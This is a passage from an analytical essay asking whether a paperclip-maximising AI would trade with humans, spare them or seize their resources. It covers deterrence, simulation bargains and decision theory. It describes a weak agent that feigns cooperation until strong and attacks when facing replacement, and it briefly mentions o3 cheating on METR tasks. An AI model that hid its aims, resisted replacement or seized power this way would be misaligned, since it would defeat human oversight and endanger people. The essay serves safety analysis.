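The agent is far better at making both, but it gives up two paperclips for every coil it makes, while the person gives up only half a paperclip. If they trade at one paperclip per coil, the person can spend an hour making two coils and exchange them for two paperclips, twice as many as they could have made in that hour. The agent gives two paperclips for coils it would have had to forgo four paperclips to make, so it gains 2 paperclips for each hour the person works. If it bargained as hard as possible, it could push the rate down towards half a paperclip per coil and gain almost 3.

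However, the person also needs food, land and energy. Suppose the agent could use those resources to make 30 paperclips an hour. If it took them, it would lose the 2 an hour it was getting from trade, for a net gain of 28. It would therefore make more paperclips by taking them, unless doing so reduced its output in other ways by 28 or more an hour.

In general, let G be what the agent gains from trading with people, R what it could make from the resources that support them, and C what it would cost to take and hold those resources. Taking pays when

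R − C > G.

Comparative advantage ensures only that G is above zero. It has no bearing on R or C.

Progress can make this worse for people. If the agent becomes ten times as productive at both tasks, it still gives up two paperclips for each coil it makes, so G stays at 2. But if it also gets ten times as much out of the person's resources, R rises to 300. People would do better if the agent stayed bad at something. If it could make 1,000 paperclips an hour but still only 50 coils, it would give up 20 paperclips for each coil, and trading at the old rate would gain it 38 per person-hour, which is more than the original R of 30 but much less than 300. An agent that couldn't make wire at all would depend on people completely, and might lose nearly all its output by harming them.

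It also matters whether the agent loses C continually or only once. Suppose that the struggle to seize one person's resources uses up a million paperclips and causes no further losses. At 28 paperclips an hour, the agent recovers its losses in about four years. A maximiser that counts paperclips over the lifetime of the universe can easily wait that long. People are safer if they can keep inflicting losses on the agent, or if an attack carries a real risk of ending its production for good.

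### Sunlight, horses and ants

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) disputes the hopeful argument that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. It argues that being able to give something up easily is no reason to do so. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, and an agent that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of its energy if it left a gap for Earth. Asking it to do so is like asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77.

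A paperclip maximiser values every clip equally, so it would care about losing even a small fraction of its energy. If a clip takes 20,000 joules to make, the sunlight that reaches Earth would power nearly nine trillion clips a second. Keeping people alive need not take that much. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone. But that power could still make 40 million clips a second, so the maximiser would want something in return.

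He gives an example of Ricardo's law in which two countries make hot dogs and buns. Trade saves the more productive country one hour of work in 26, and the other country five hours in 50. He accepts that calculation but says it assumes that everyone's labour goes on existing. Horses could still pull things after the car arrived, but it wasn't always profitable to give them enough hay to live on, and many went to the glue factory. To keep its sunlight through trade, humanity would have to use it to produce more of what a superintelligence wants than the superintelligence could produce with the same light. He thinks it would be "rather odd" if people could do that.

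This is a strong argument that R is greater than G for an agent with that much technology, but it is less informative about C. Horses couldn't stop their owners from replacing them with cars, and an agent that has already surrounded the Sun probably has little to fear from people either. Long before an agent reaches that stage, though, C could be high enough to make cooperation the better choice.

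Another common argument against expecting an AI to trade with people is that people don't trade with ants. In her 2023 essay *We Don't Trade with Ants*, AI researcher Katja Grace argued that ants could do a lot for people, such as cleaning places that are hard to reach or staying out of kitchens in exchange for food. She said the main obstacle to such deals is that people can't communicate with ants, whereas people and advanced AIs could talk to each other.

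Grace seems right about why the deals don't happen. A maximiser with a good model of human preferences would be even better placed to deal with people, because it would know which offers they were likely to accept. That could raise G considerably. But someone who could talk to ants might still build a car park over their nest. To prevent that, the ants would have to offer services worth more than the car park, or at least more than the extra cost of building it elsewhere.

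### An agent indifferent to the place where people live

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turn the argument about resources into a mathematical model that divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent splits its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one, which may use up or produce resources. Its utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the final state of each region. It is indifferent to a region if it assigns the same value to every state that region could be in. A paperclip maximiser isn't quite indifferent to the region where people live, because it would prefer that region to be full of paperclips, but it doesn't care about the people in it.

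Their main theorem concerns an agent that could gather resources in a region it is indifferent to without any permanent loss. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make but later return it. If the agent could use those resources to do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy includes some action that produces resources in that region. An agent that cares a little about the region will still act there if its gain elsewhere is larger than the biggest difference that anything in the region could make to its utility.

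They illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. The agent can get a unit of energy by burning a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns the bit into an X. It can use a unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Suppose people live in a region of four bits, which they like to keep as 1011. The agent cares only about the number of 1s in another region, which starts as 0000.

| What the agent does | People's region | The other region | Utility |
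| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves people alone, burning two of its own bits to change the other two | 1011 | XX11 | 2 |
| Burns all four of the people's bits | XXXX | 1111 | 4 |

Giving the agent a preference about people's region doesn't necessarily help them. If it also valued 1s there, it would turn almost every bit into a 1 or burn it, regardless of how the people wanted the bits arranged.

The theorem shows only that the agent will do *something* in people's region that produces resources, and buying wire from them would count. People lose everything in the toy universe because the agent can get energy only by burning bits and nobody can stop it. Hall and Waser had earlier suggested that powerful AIs would behave ethically because cooperation is useful to them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent will cooperate only as long as it gains more that way than by taking what it wants.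 They think it reasonable to expect cooperation from a machine that isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

They also argue that plentiful resources elsewhere are not enough to make a powerful agent leave people alone, because it can use the asteroids and Earth as well. Anyone who claims it would leave Earth alone has to show that stripping the planet would use up more resources than it yielded. An average square metre of land receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and its living matter holds around 10⁸ joules of chemical energy. That is only about ten days of sunlight, so most of the long-term value is in the land itself.

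The agent in this model always finds the best strategy. It exists outside the universe it acts on, so nobody can damage it or switch it off unless a scenario explicitly allows this. The model can include other agents only if the agent can already predict their responses to it. A real maximiser would first have to work out how people would respond, which requires a model of their preferences.

### What makes taking expensive

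The economist Henry Thompson is more optimistic. His *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025) asks when an AI that gives human welfare no weight would trade with people instead of robbing them. In his basic model, a paperclip maximiser needs zinc that people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and people can pay to punish theft. They might fine the AI, limit its electricity and computing power, or cut off its internet access.

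Suppose buying the zinc is worth 20 clips to the maximiser and stealing it is worth 30, but it loses 50 if people punish the theft. If it expects punishment, it buys. But people will punish a theft only if it harms them more than punishing it would. A maximiser that knew what people valued would therefore know which thefts they would tolerate.

Thompson then considers cases in which people are in a progressively worse position. If they can't punish the agent but can move to a rival AI's territory, the agent has to limit what it takes or they will leave. If there are no rivals, a patient agent still has an "encompassing interest" in people's output, like a dictator who wants to collect taxes next year as well as this year. If the agent has no long-term stake in people, they can threaten to produce only enough to live on. The agent can't steal goods that don't exist yet, so it pays for them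 in advance. Thompson concludes that the very worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the agent nor leave, and the agent is short-sighted.

To illustrate the dictator's calculation, suppose people make 100 coils a year if the agent takes nothing, and one coil fewer for each percentage point of their output that it plans to take. If it seizes everything without warning, it gets 100 coils, and people make nothing in later years. If it takes half every year, they make 50 and it gets 25. After five years it has collected 125, so a patient agent prefers to tax them.

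But this calculation assumes that the agent takes only what people produce, and Yudkowsky is worried about an agent that takes the land and energy they use to produce it. Suppose the agent could spend two years removing the people and building machines on their land, which would then make 500 coils a year. A short-sighted agent wouldn't bother, but a patient one would give up 50 coils in taxes to collect 500 a year afterwards. So patience protects people only if the agent can't find a better use for their land and energy. Their threat to stop working also wouldn't deter an agent that would rather have the land.

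Rival AIs that need human workers may compete to treat them well, but rivals may also race each other to seize the riverside field. Thompson mentions an argument by the economist Joshua Gans that a paperclip maximiser might hold back because it couldn't control the other AIs it would have to send out to gather resources. This would raise C in the inequality. Thompson considers the harder case of an agent strong enough to control those AIs.

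Law could also raise C and make trade more attractive. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that without legal rights, people and a misaligned AI each have reason to strike first. They propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue, so that both sides can expect to gain from a long series of small trades.

Suppose the agent has to hand over two paperclips before the person delivers the two coils, which are worth four paperclips to the agent. If the chance of delivery is h, the agent can expect to gain 4h − 2, so it won't trade unless delivery is more likely than not. If a court reliably enforces the deal, the agent gains 2 every time. Once the agent owns a factory and a bank account, it also has something the court can take away. This is probably the most practical of the proposals for an agent about as strong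 as a large company. It works only as long as courts can enforce their judgments against the agent, and a maximiser that trades successfully will have more and more resources to resist them.

### When a weaker agent would gamble

An agent doesn't have to be sure of winning to attack. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, bases the question on how the AI's prospects under cooperation compare with what it can expect from successful and failed aggression. Let K be the number of paperclips it expects if it cooperates, W if it attacks and wins, and F if it attacks and loses. Attacking is better when its chance of winning is greater than

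(K − F) / (W − F).

Suppose cooperation would yield a trillion paperclips, victory a trillion trillion, and defeat none. The agent should then attack if its chance of winning is better than one in a trillion. A pure maximiser is extremely hard to persuade to cooperate, because it never has enough paperclips. If a different agent's utility levelled off, so that a trillion paperclips gave it 90% of its maximum possible utility, it should attack only if its chance of winning were above 90%.

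Shulman therefore suggests building AIs whose demands people can satisfy with few resources. Another suggestion is that people credibly commit to making cooperation closer in value, for the AI, to a successful attack. In a separate abstract, *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, Shulman proposes making AIs averse to risk. These measures could help with AIs that people have yet to design. They are of little use with an existing paperclip maximiser, which is by definition neutral about risk and would much prefer a 1% chance of a trillion trillion paperclips to a guaranteed trillion.

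A weak maximiser can also wait before attacking. Suppose its chance of winning is 1% now but will rise to 50% in ten years if it behaves well and nobody becomes suspicious. Attacking now would yield 10²² paperclips on average, while waiting would yield 5 × 10²³, so it spends the ten years as a helpful business partner. But if it learns that people will replace it next month with a system that makes thumbtacks, waiting would yield almost no paperclips, so it attacks at once.

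This makes ordinary signs of cooperation hard to interpret. Whether the agent cooperated would depend more on its expecting to become strong than on its being weak. People could prevent the attack by keeping its chances of success from improving, but they would also have to avoid making the agent think it had nothing to lose.

### Whether the agent would become strong enough

Cooperating with people stops yielding more paperclips once the agent is powerful enough to take what it wants easily. Philosophers disagree about whether AIs would try to become that powerful. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for those outcomes, that it can bring about. He proves that an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to prefer a position that offers everything another does and more.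 But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and he also proves that no measure of power can rank every such choice in a way that predicts what these agents will do.

Tarsney finds that his results are more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which an agent with almost any goal would find attractive. They are less informative about a world with many powerful parties, where seeking power is risky and rules out some desirable things, such as a quiet private life.

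A paperclip maximiser is easier to predict than Tarsney's random agents because its goal is known. It has no desire for a quiet life, so in a world where many agents hold power, only the risks and the loss of paperclips would deter it from seeking more power. Tarsney also notes that one agent's power need not come at the expense of others. If everyone in a group of friends accepts any suggestion about pizza toppings, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. A maximiser in an equally obliging town could get a lot of wire just by asking, but it would come into conflict with people once it wanted the resources they needed to live.

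David Thorstad is more sceptical. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he accepts that power would help agents with many different goals, but denies that this shows they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

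That is a good objection to predictions about AIs in general, but a paperclip maximiser has no other values to restrain it. It would rob the bank whenever it expected more paperclips from doing so. Thorstad's argument is about whether anyone will build an AI with such extreme priorities. He reports asking GPT-4o what it would do if it were a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked about giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. Like Barnett's observations about GPT-4, this suggests that a careless instruction won't produce a maximiser. However, o3 also gave METR the right answers and cheated anyway.

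Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who show that for most ways of assigning rewards to situations, an agent tends to do better by keeping its options open, and therefore by avoiding shutdown. He imagines replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there. Either this is an easy way to make AIs safe, or counting options is a poor way to predict what they will do. This is a good objection to the theorem, but a paperclip maximiser would stay out of Dreamland however many options it offered, because there are no paperclips there.

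In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) raises what he calls the wise fool problem. Like Loosemore, and like Müller and Cannon, he objects that the agent is supposed to be wise enough to overcome humanity yet too foolish to appreciate the reasons not to. A maximiser could understand those reasons without caring about them, but Thorstad is right to ask how it would overcome humanity when it starts with limited resources and faces active opposition. The power-seeking theorems describe what an agent would choose from a given set of options, and they don't show that a maximiser with one factory could ever gain the option of ignoring everybody else. Whether it could depends on what people and rival AIs do while it is still weak, which is when it has the most to gain from knowing what they want.

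## Weighing simulations, commitments and distant agents

By the earlier calculations, a maximiser strong enough to ignore everybody on Earth has no reason to learn what people want. But those calculations assume that it is dominant, and it might not be sure of that. Its world could be a simulation that somebody else controls. There could also be other civilisations, some too far away ever to reach and some that it will eventually meet.

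### A simulator who rewards mercy

Bostrom mentions in a note that a superintelligent agent may think it fairly likely that another superintelligence is simulating its world. The agent's reasons for acting then depend on which kinds of simulation it thinks most likely.

Rolf Nelson had based a proposal on this idea in 2007. People would promise that if they ever built a friendly superintelligence, they would ask it to recreate the hostile AI they might have built instead and to give the copy the same observations. If the copy set about destroying humanity, they would switch it off. If it spared people, they would let it achieve its goal. A real hostile AI that had read about the promise couldn't be sure it wasn't the copy.

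*Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), a blog page about the scheme, lists several ways the scheme could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it considered whether the world was simulated. Its designers might be so sure that their world is real that they program this into the AI as an axiom. Or its goal might refer only to things outside any simulation. The page describes the chance of success as small but not negligible.

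A paperclip maximiser may well have a goal of that last kind. The goal of Nelson's AI was to finish a long calculation, which a computer can actually do inside a simulation, but simulated paperclips may not count as paperclips. If they don't, a simulator would have to reward the maximiser outside the simulation.

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that a friendly superintelligence, if humanity builds one, should run many simulations of societies about to build advanced AI. Some of the simulated AIs would take over their worlds. Any that left people free on Earth, and bound itself to do so for at least a billion years, would get ten real planets. One that harmed people could expect at most a server to run on. Giving up one planet for a chance at ten is worthwhile for the maximiser if the chance that it is in such a simulation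 is above one in eleven.

A more generous simulator could persuade a much more sceptical agent. Suppose the maximiser can make a trillion clips if its world is real, and sparing people reduces that by 1,000, or a billionth. A simulator would reward it for sparing them with a billion clips, a thousandth of the total. If p is the chance that such a simulator exists and is running the agent's world, sparing people gains p × 1,000,000,000 clips on average and loses about 1,000. Sparing them therefore produces more clips on average if p is above about one in a million.

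A billionth is a reasonable guess at how much the agent would give up, since Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light. For an agent that can reach other galaxies, one planet is a far smaller share of the total, but the agent might lose more by starting later. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts one five-billionth of the reachable universe permanently out of reach, so a five-year delay would lose a billionth. If other civilisations are also expanding, Matolcsi thinks a one-year delay could lose as much as a hundred-millionth, and p would then have to be above one in 100,000.

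### Simulators who reward the opposite

A simulator might equally pay a billion clips to an agent that *didn't* spare people, perhaps because it wanted to find ruthless agents and recruit them. If q is the chance of that kind of simulator, the average gain from sparing people is roughly (p − q) × 1,000,000,000 − 1,000 clips. (The cost falls slightly when simulations are likely, since the agent loses real clips only if its world is real.)

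| Chance of a simulator who rewards sparing people | Chance of one who rewards the opposite | Average gain from sparing people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a million | 0 | 0 |
| 3 in a million | 0 | 2,000 |
| 3 in a million | 2 in a million | 0 |
| 3 in a million | 3 in a million | −1,000 |
| 10% | 10% | −800 |
| 10% | 9.9% | about 999,000 |

Even a 10% chance of a friendly simulator doesn't help people if a hostile one is equally likely. But a slight difference between the two probabilities can matter a thousand times more than the paperclips lost by sparing people, whether it favours sparing them or not.

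Nate Soares sees no particular reason to expect simulators to reward kindness to humans. Simulators could want any number of things, and an agent can't satisfy them all. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Bernard Arnault, who would run out of money before he had spent $77 on each of three billion different things. Matolcsi answers that someone who simulates Earth just as it builds advanced AI is quite likely to be a descendant of the people there, and that such descendants have at least as good a reason to run the simulation as a hostile AI would. That seems plausible, but it is a guess about the motives of unknown beings.

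Lucius Bushnaq, commenting on Matolcsi's post, suggests that a victorious AI could also simulate its own early days. It could do this with few resources, and so many times that its younger self would think it was probably in one of these simulations, where sparing people brought no reward. This shouldn't change a pure maximiser's decision. If r is the chance that its world is real, sparing people is worthwhile when p × 1,000,000,000 is more than r × 1,000. Extra simulations that offer no reward reduce p and r in the same proportion, so the comparison stays the same. Matolcsi points out in reply that the victorious AI would have to outbid the friendly simulators to change the answer.

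All this gives a seemingly dominant agent a reason to study human preferences. Suppose it thinks p − q is equally likely to be three in a million or minus three in a million. Sparing people would gain it 2,000 clips in the first case and lose it 4,000 in the second, so without further information it wouldn't spare them. If it could learn which case it was in by studying people, it would spare them only in the first, for an average gain of 1,000 clips. That is a billionth of all the clips it could ever make, and the same number it would give up to spare people.

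Matolcsi treats working out what the simulators want as an ordinary prediction problem, like those an AI faces when learning which answers people will reward. The agent needs only a model of human preferences to make this prediction, but it must also act on that model to collect the reward. Matolcsi would give the agent ten planets for leaving people alive and free, but only two if it killed everyone and ran scans of their brains in a virtual world.

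The agent would also have to commit early, because in Matolcsi's scheme it earns the reward only if it commits before it is clever enough to test whether its world is real. As it spreads through space, it will come to doubt that anybody would simulate so much, so a maximiser that had already filled the galaxy with factories probably could not be persuaded.

### Whether the friendly simulators could afford it

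Soares argued in 2022 that decision theory doesn't guarantee people good outcomes. A maximiser might follow a decision theory that lets it cooperate with distant agents, but it would still cooperate only when that led to more clips. In the discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he sets simulations aside and asks who would offer the AI something in return for sparing people, and what they would offer.

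He puts the question in terms of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the world keeps branching and humanity may survive in some branches and not in others. If a doomed branch is 75 even coin tosses away from success, the branches that succeed have only about one part in 4 × 10²² of the total weight. He thinks they would struggle to secure a single star for the others even if they gave up everything they had. In the example with a trillion clips, branches that offer a thousandth of their resources can make up for a loss of a billionth only if they have at least a millionth of the weight, which corresponds to about 20 coin tosses. If they offered everything, they would need only a billionth of the weight, or about 30 tosses.

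Matolcsi doubts that success is so unlikely, and says the offers could come from any civilisation roughly like ours, even one that diverged 200 years ago. Soares replies that such civilisations would have far more lost populations to rescue and less to spare for each. After a private discussion, Soares conceded that he had been wrong to claim that civilisations couldn't aim their offers accurately enough at AIs that really existed. He still expects the outcome to be strange rather than nice, because most of those making offers might be aliens with purposes of their own.

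The payers also have to want to pay. Wei Dai, another commenter, compares Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up, which the adult will ignore. Matolcsi thinks an adult who had become rich would usually honour a solemn vow to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on toys. The maximiser can't check either prediction, so to estimate how likely payment is, it has to know how people treat promises they no longer have a selfish reason to keep.

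### Promises from when the agent was weak

People might let the maximiser grow on condition that it spares them. Its decision theory would partly determine whether it has a reason to keep the bargain once it is dominant.

*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) describes the two main rival decision theories. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that gives the best distribution over outcomes. Causal decision theory does the same but holds fixed whatever the agent can't control. Once people have released the maximiser, a maximiser that follows causal decision theory treats their decision as fixed and breaks its promise, unless it has already bound itself to keep it.

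Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory partly to avoid that result. *On Functional Decision Theory* discusses one of their test cases, in which a player can take one or both of two transparent boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1 million if a predictor expected the player to take only that box. Taking both always gains the player an extra $1,000, yet nearly everyone who takes only the second box leaves with $1 million, and most people who take both leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that taking one box is rational. The essay presents this as a dispute about what rationality is, because on the standard view, players who take both choose correctly in the situation they face.

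The released maximiser resembles a player looking at a full box. Suppose people release an agent that would keep its word with probability a, and one that would break it with probability b. If keeping its word costs a fraction c of its clips, an agent that reasons in this way should keep it when

a × (1 − c) > b.

Let a be 60% and b be 59%, so that people can barely tell the two kinds apart. If the agent promised half the universe, keeping its word yields 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the possible clips on average, while breaking it yields 59%. If it promised only a billionth, keeping its word yields almost 60%. So people who are poor judges of AIs might be able to bargain for a planet, though not for half the universe.

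Soares thinks even a planet is too much to hope for. A superintelligence could examine how people had made their decision and become almost certain that its own future conduct had no effect on that decision. In that case a and b are equal, and keeping the promise only loses clips.

Bostrom describes a commitment that doesn't rely on such reasoning, in which an agent can make keeping its earlier commitments a final goal and let others verify the change. He also allows that a superintelligence without rivals might keep a binding commitment not to develop some technology, even after the commitment became inconvenient. A commitment not to dismantle Earth could last in the same way, but people would have to obtain it while they could still withhold something from the agent and inspect its code. With this added final goal, the agent would no longer be a pure paperclip maximiser.

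Whichever agent comes to dominate may not keep promises out of functional reasoning. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that agents who follow theories of this kind won't necessarily gain more resources than others. If the agent does keep a promise to leave people alive, it has to keep the people themselves, because records of them wouldn't be enough. It needs to model their wishes only if the promise was vague, such as "don't harm us".

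### Acting as distant agents might

Evidential reasoning could make a maximiser generous to agents it will never meet. Suppose it has a heap of scrap that would make either a million paperclips or ten million staples. In a distant galaxy, a similar agent that wants only staples has scrap that would make either a million staples or ten million paperclips. They can't communicate. The maximiser might reason as follows:

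1. The other agent faces the same choice in reverse and thinks much as I do.
2. If I make staples for it, that is evidence that it makes paperclips for me. I would put the chance at 80%.
3. If I make paperclips for myself, the chance that it helps me is only 20%.
4. Helping leads to 0.8 × 10 million = 8 million paperclips on average. Refusing leads to 1 million + 0.2 × 10 million = 3 million.

The evidential maximiser therefore makes staples. A causal maximiser would keep the scrap, because its choice can't affect a distant galaxy and keeping the scrap yields a million more paperclips whatever the chance that the other agent helps. The evidential case for making staples holds only if the other agent is more likely to help when the maximiser makes them than when it refuses, by more than ten percentage points in this case. If the two agents' choices were unrelated, the maximiser should refuse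 under both theories.

Caspar Oesterheld developed this idea in 2017 in his work on cooperation through correlated decisions. He argues that if the universe is large enough to contain many agents who reason alike, each has reason to act on a compromise between all their values. Bostrom had noted that an evidential agent might even adopt a final goal of helping such agents, although it could get the same result by acting as if it had that goal.

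The altruism extends only to agents whose choices are linked to the maximiser's. People on Earth probably make decisions too differently to be among them. The maximiser also gains no paperclips when other AIs spare their makers. It would have a reason to spare people only if some of the linked agents wanted that and could make paperclips in return. A civilisation that had built a friendly AI might be one of the linked agents, but so might many AIs with no interest in people. To find the right compromise, the maximiser has to estimate what all the linked agents want and how common each kind is.

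In a 2014 paper, Bostrom suggested giving AIs "porous" values, which other superintelligences could influence using few resources. A distant civilisation could then persuade such an AI to be kind without giving up much. The maximiser's values are close to the opposite, because it always wants more paperclips and each one takes matter to make. Like Shulman's suggestion about modest demands, Bostrom's is advice for designers.

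### People as a sample of evolved minds

Even a causal agent might care about other civilisations if it expected to meet them. Humans would then be useful evidence, because they are the only intelligent species it has observed closely. Bostrom expects that intelligent aliens would have evolved, and would therefore probably have motives involving food, injury, predators and offspring. Members of a social species might also be loyal to their group, resent free-riders and worry about their reputations. An AI built by aliens needn't share any of these motives, but a model of its makers could help explain what it was for.

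Suppose the maximiser thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it will have to divide a region of space with an evolved civilisation, and the region could supply 10³⁰ paperclips. If understanding people would improve its share by one part in a million, that understanding is worth

0.001 × 0.000001 × 10³⁰ = 10²¹ paperclips.

If storing detailed records of people takes matter that would make 10¹⁸ paperclips, the records are worth keeping. They might have to last a long time, since Matolcsi thinks any expanding civilisation is probably at least 100 million light years away. A single species is also a small sample, and the agent would learn little from people about very different aliens.

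So a dominant agent that might meet other evolved minds should keep its model of human preferences, or at least enough records to rebuild it, even when no people are left to predict.

The maximiser might also be able to trade the records. Soares thinks aliens who felt sorry for humanity might buy stored copies of people from the AI that killed them, and perhaps give the copies somewhere to live. That would give the maximiser a reason to scan people carefully before it took them apart.

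Bostrom has since written about a "cosmic host", meaning powerful agents elsewhere whose preferences may already set the norms that a new superintelligence should respect. He argues that people should want the AIs they build to be good cosmic citizens. A maximiser would respect the norms only as far as the host could increase or reduce its supply of paperclips. It would need living people if the host insisted that newcomers leave their creators alive, but records would be enough if the host only wanted to know what sort of creatures they had been.
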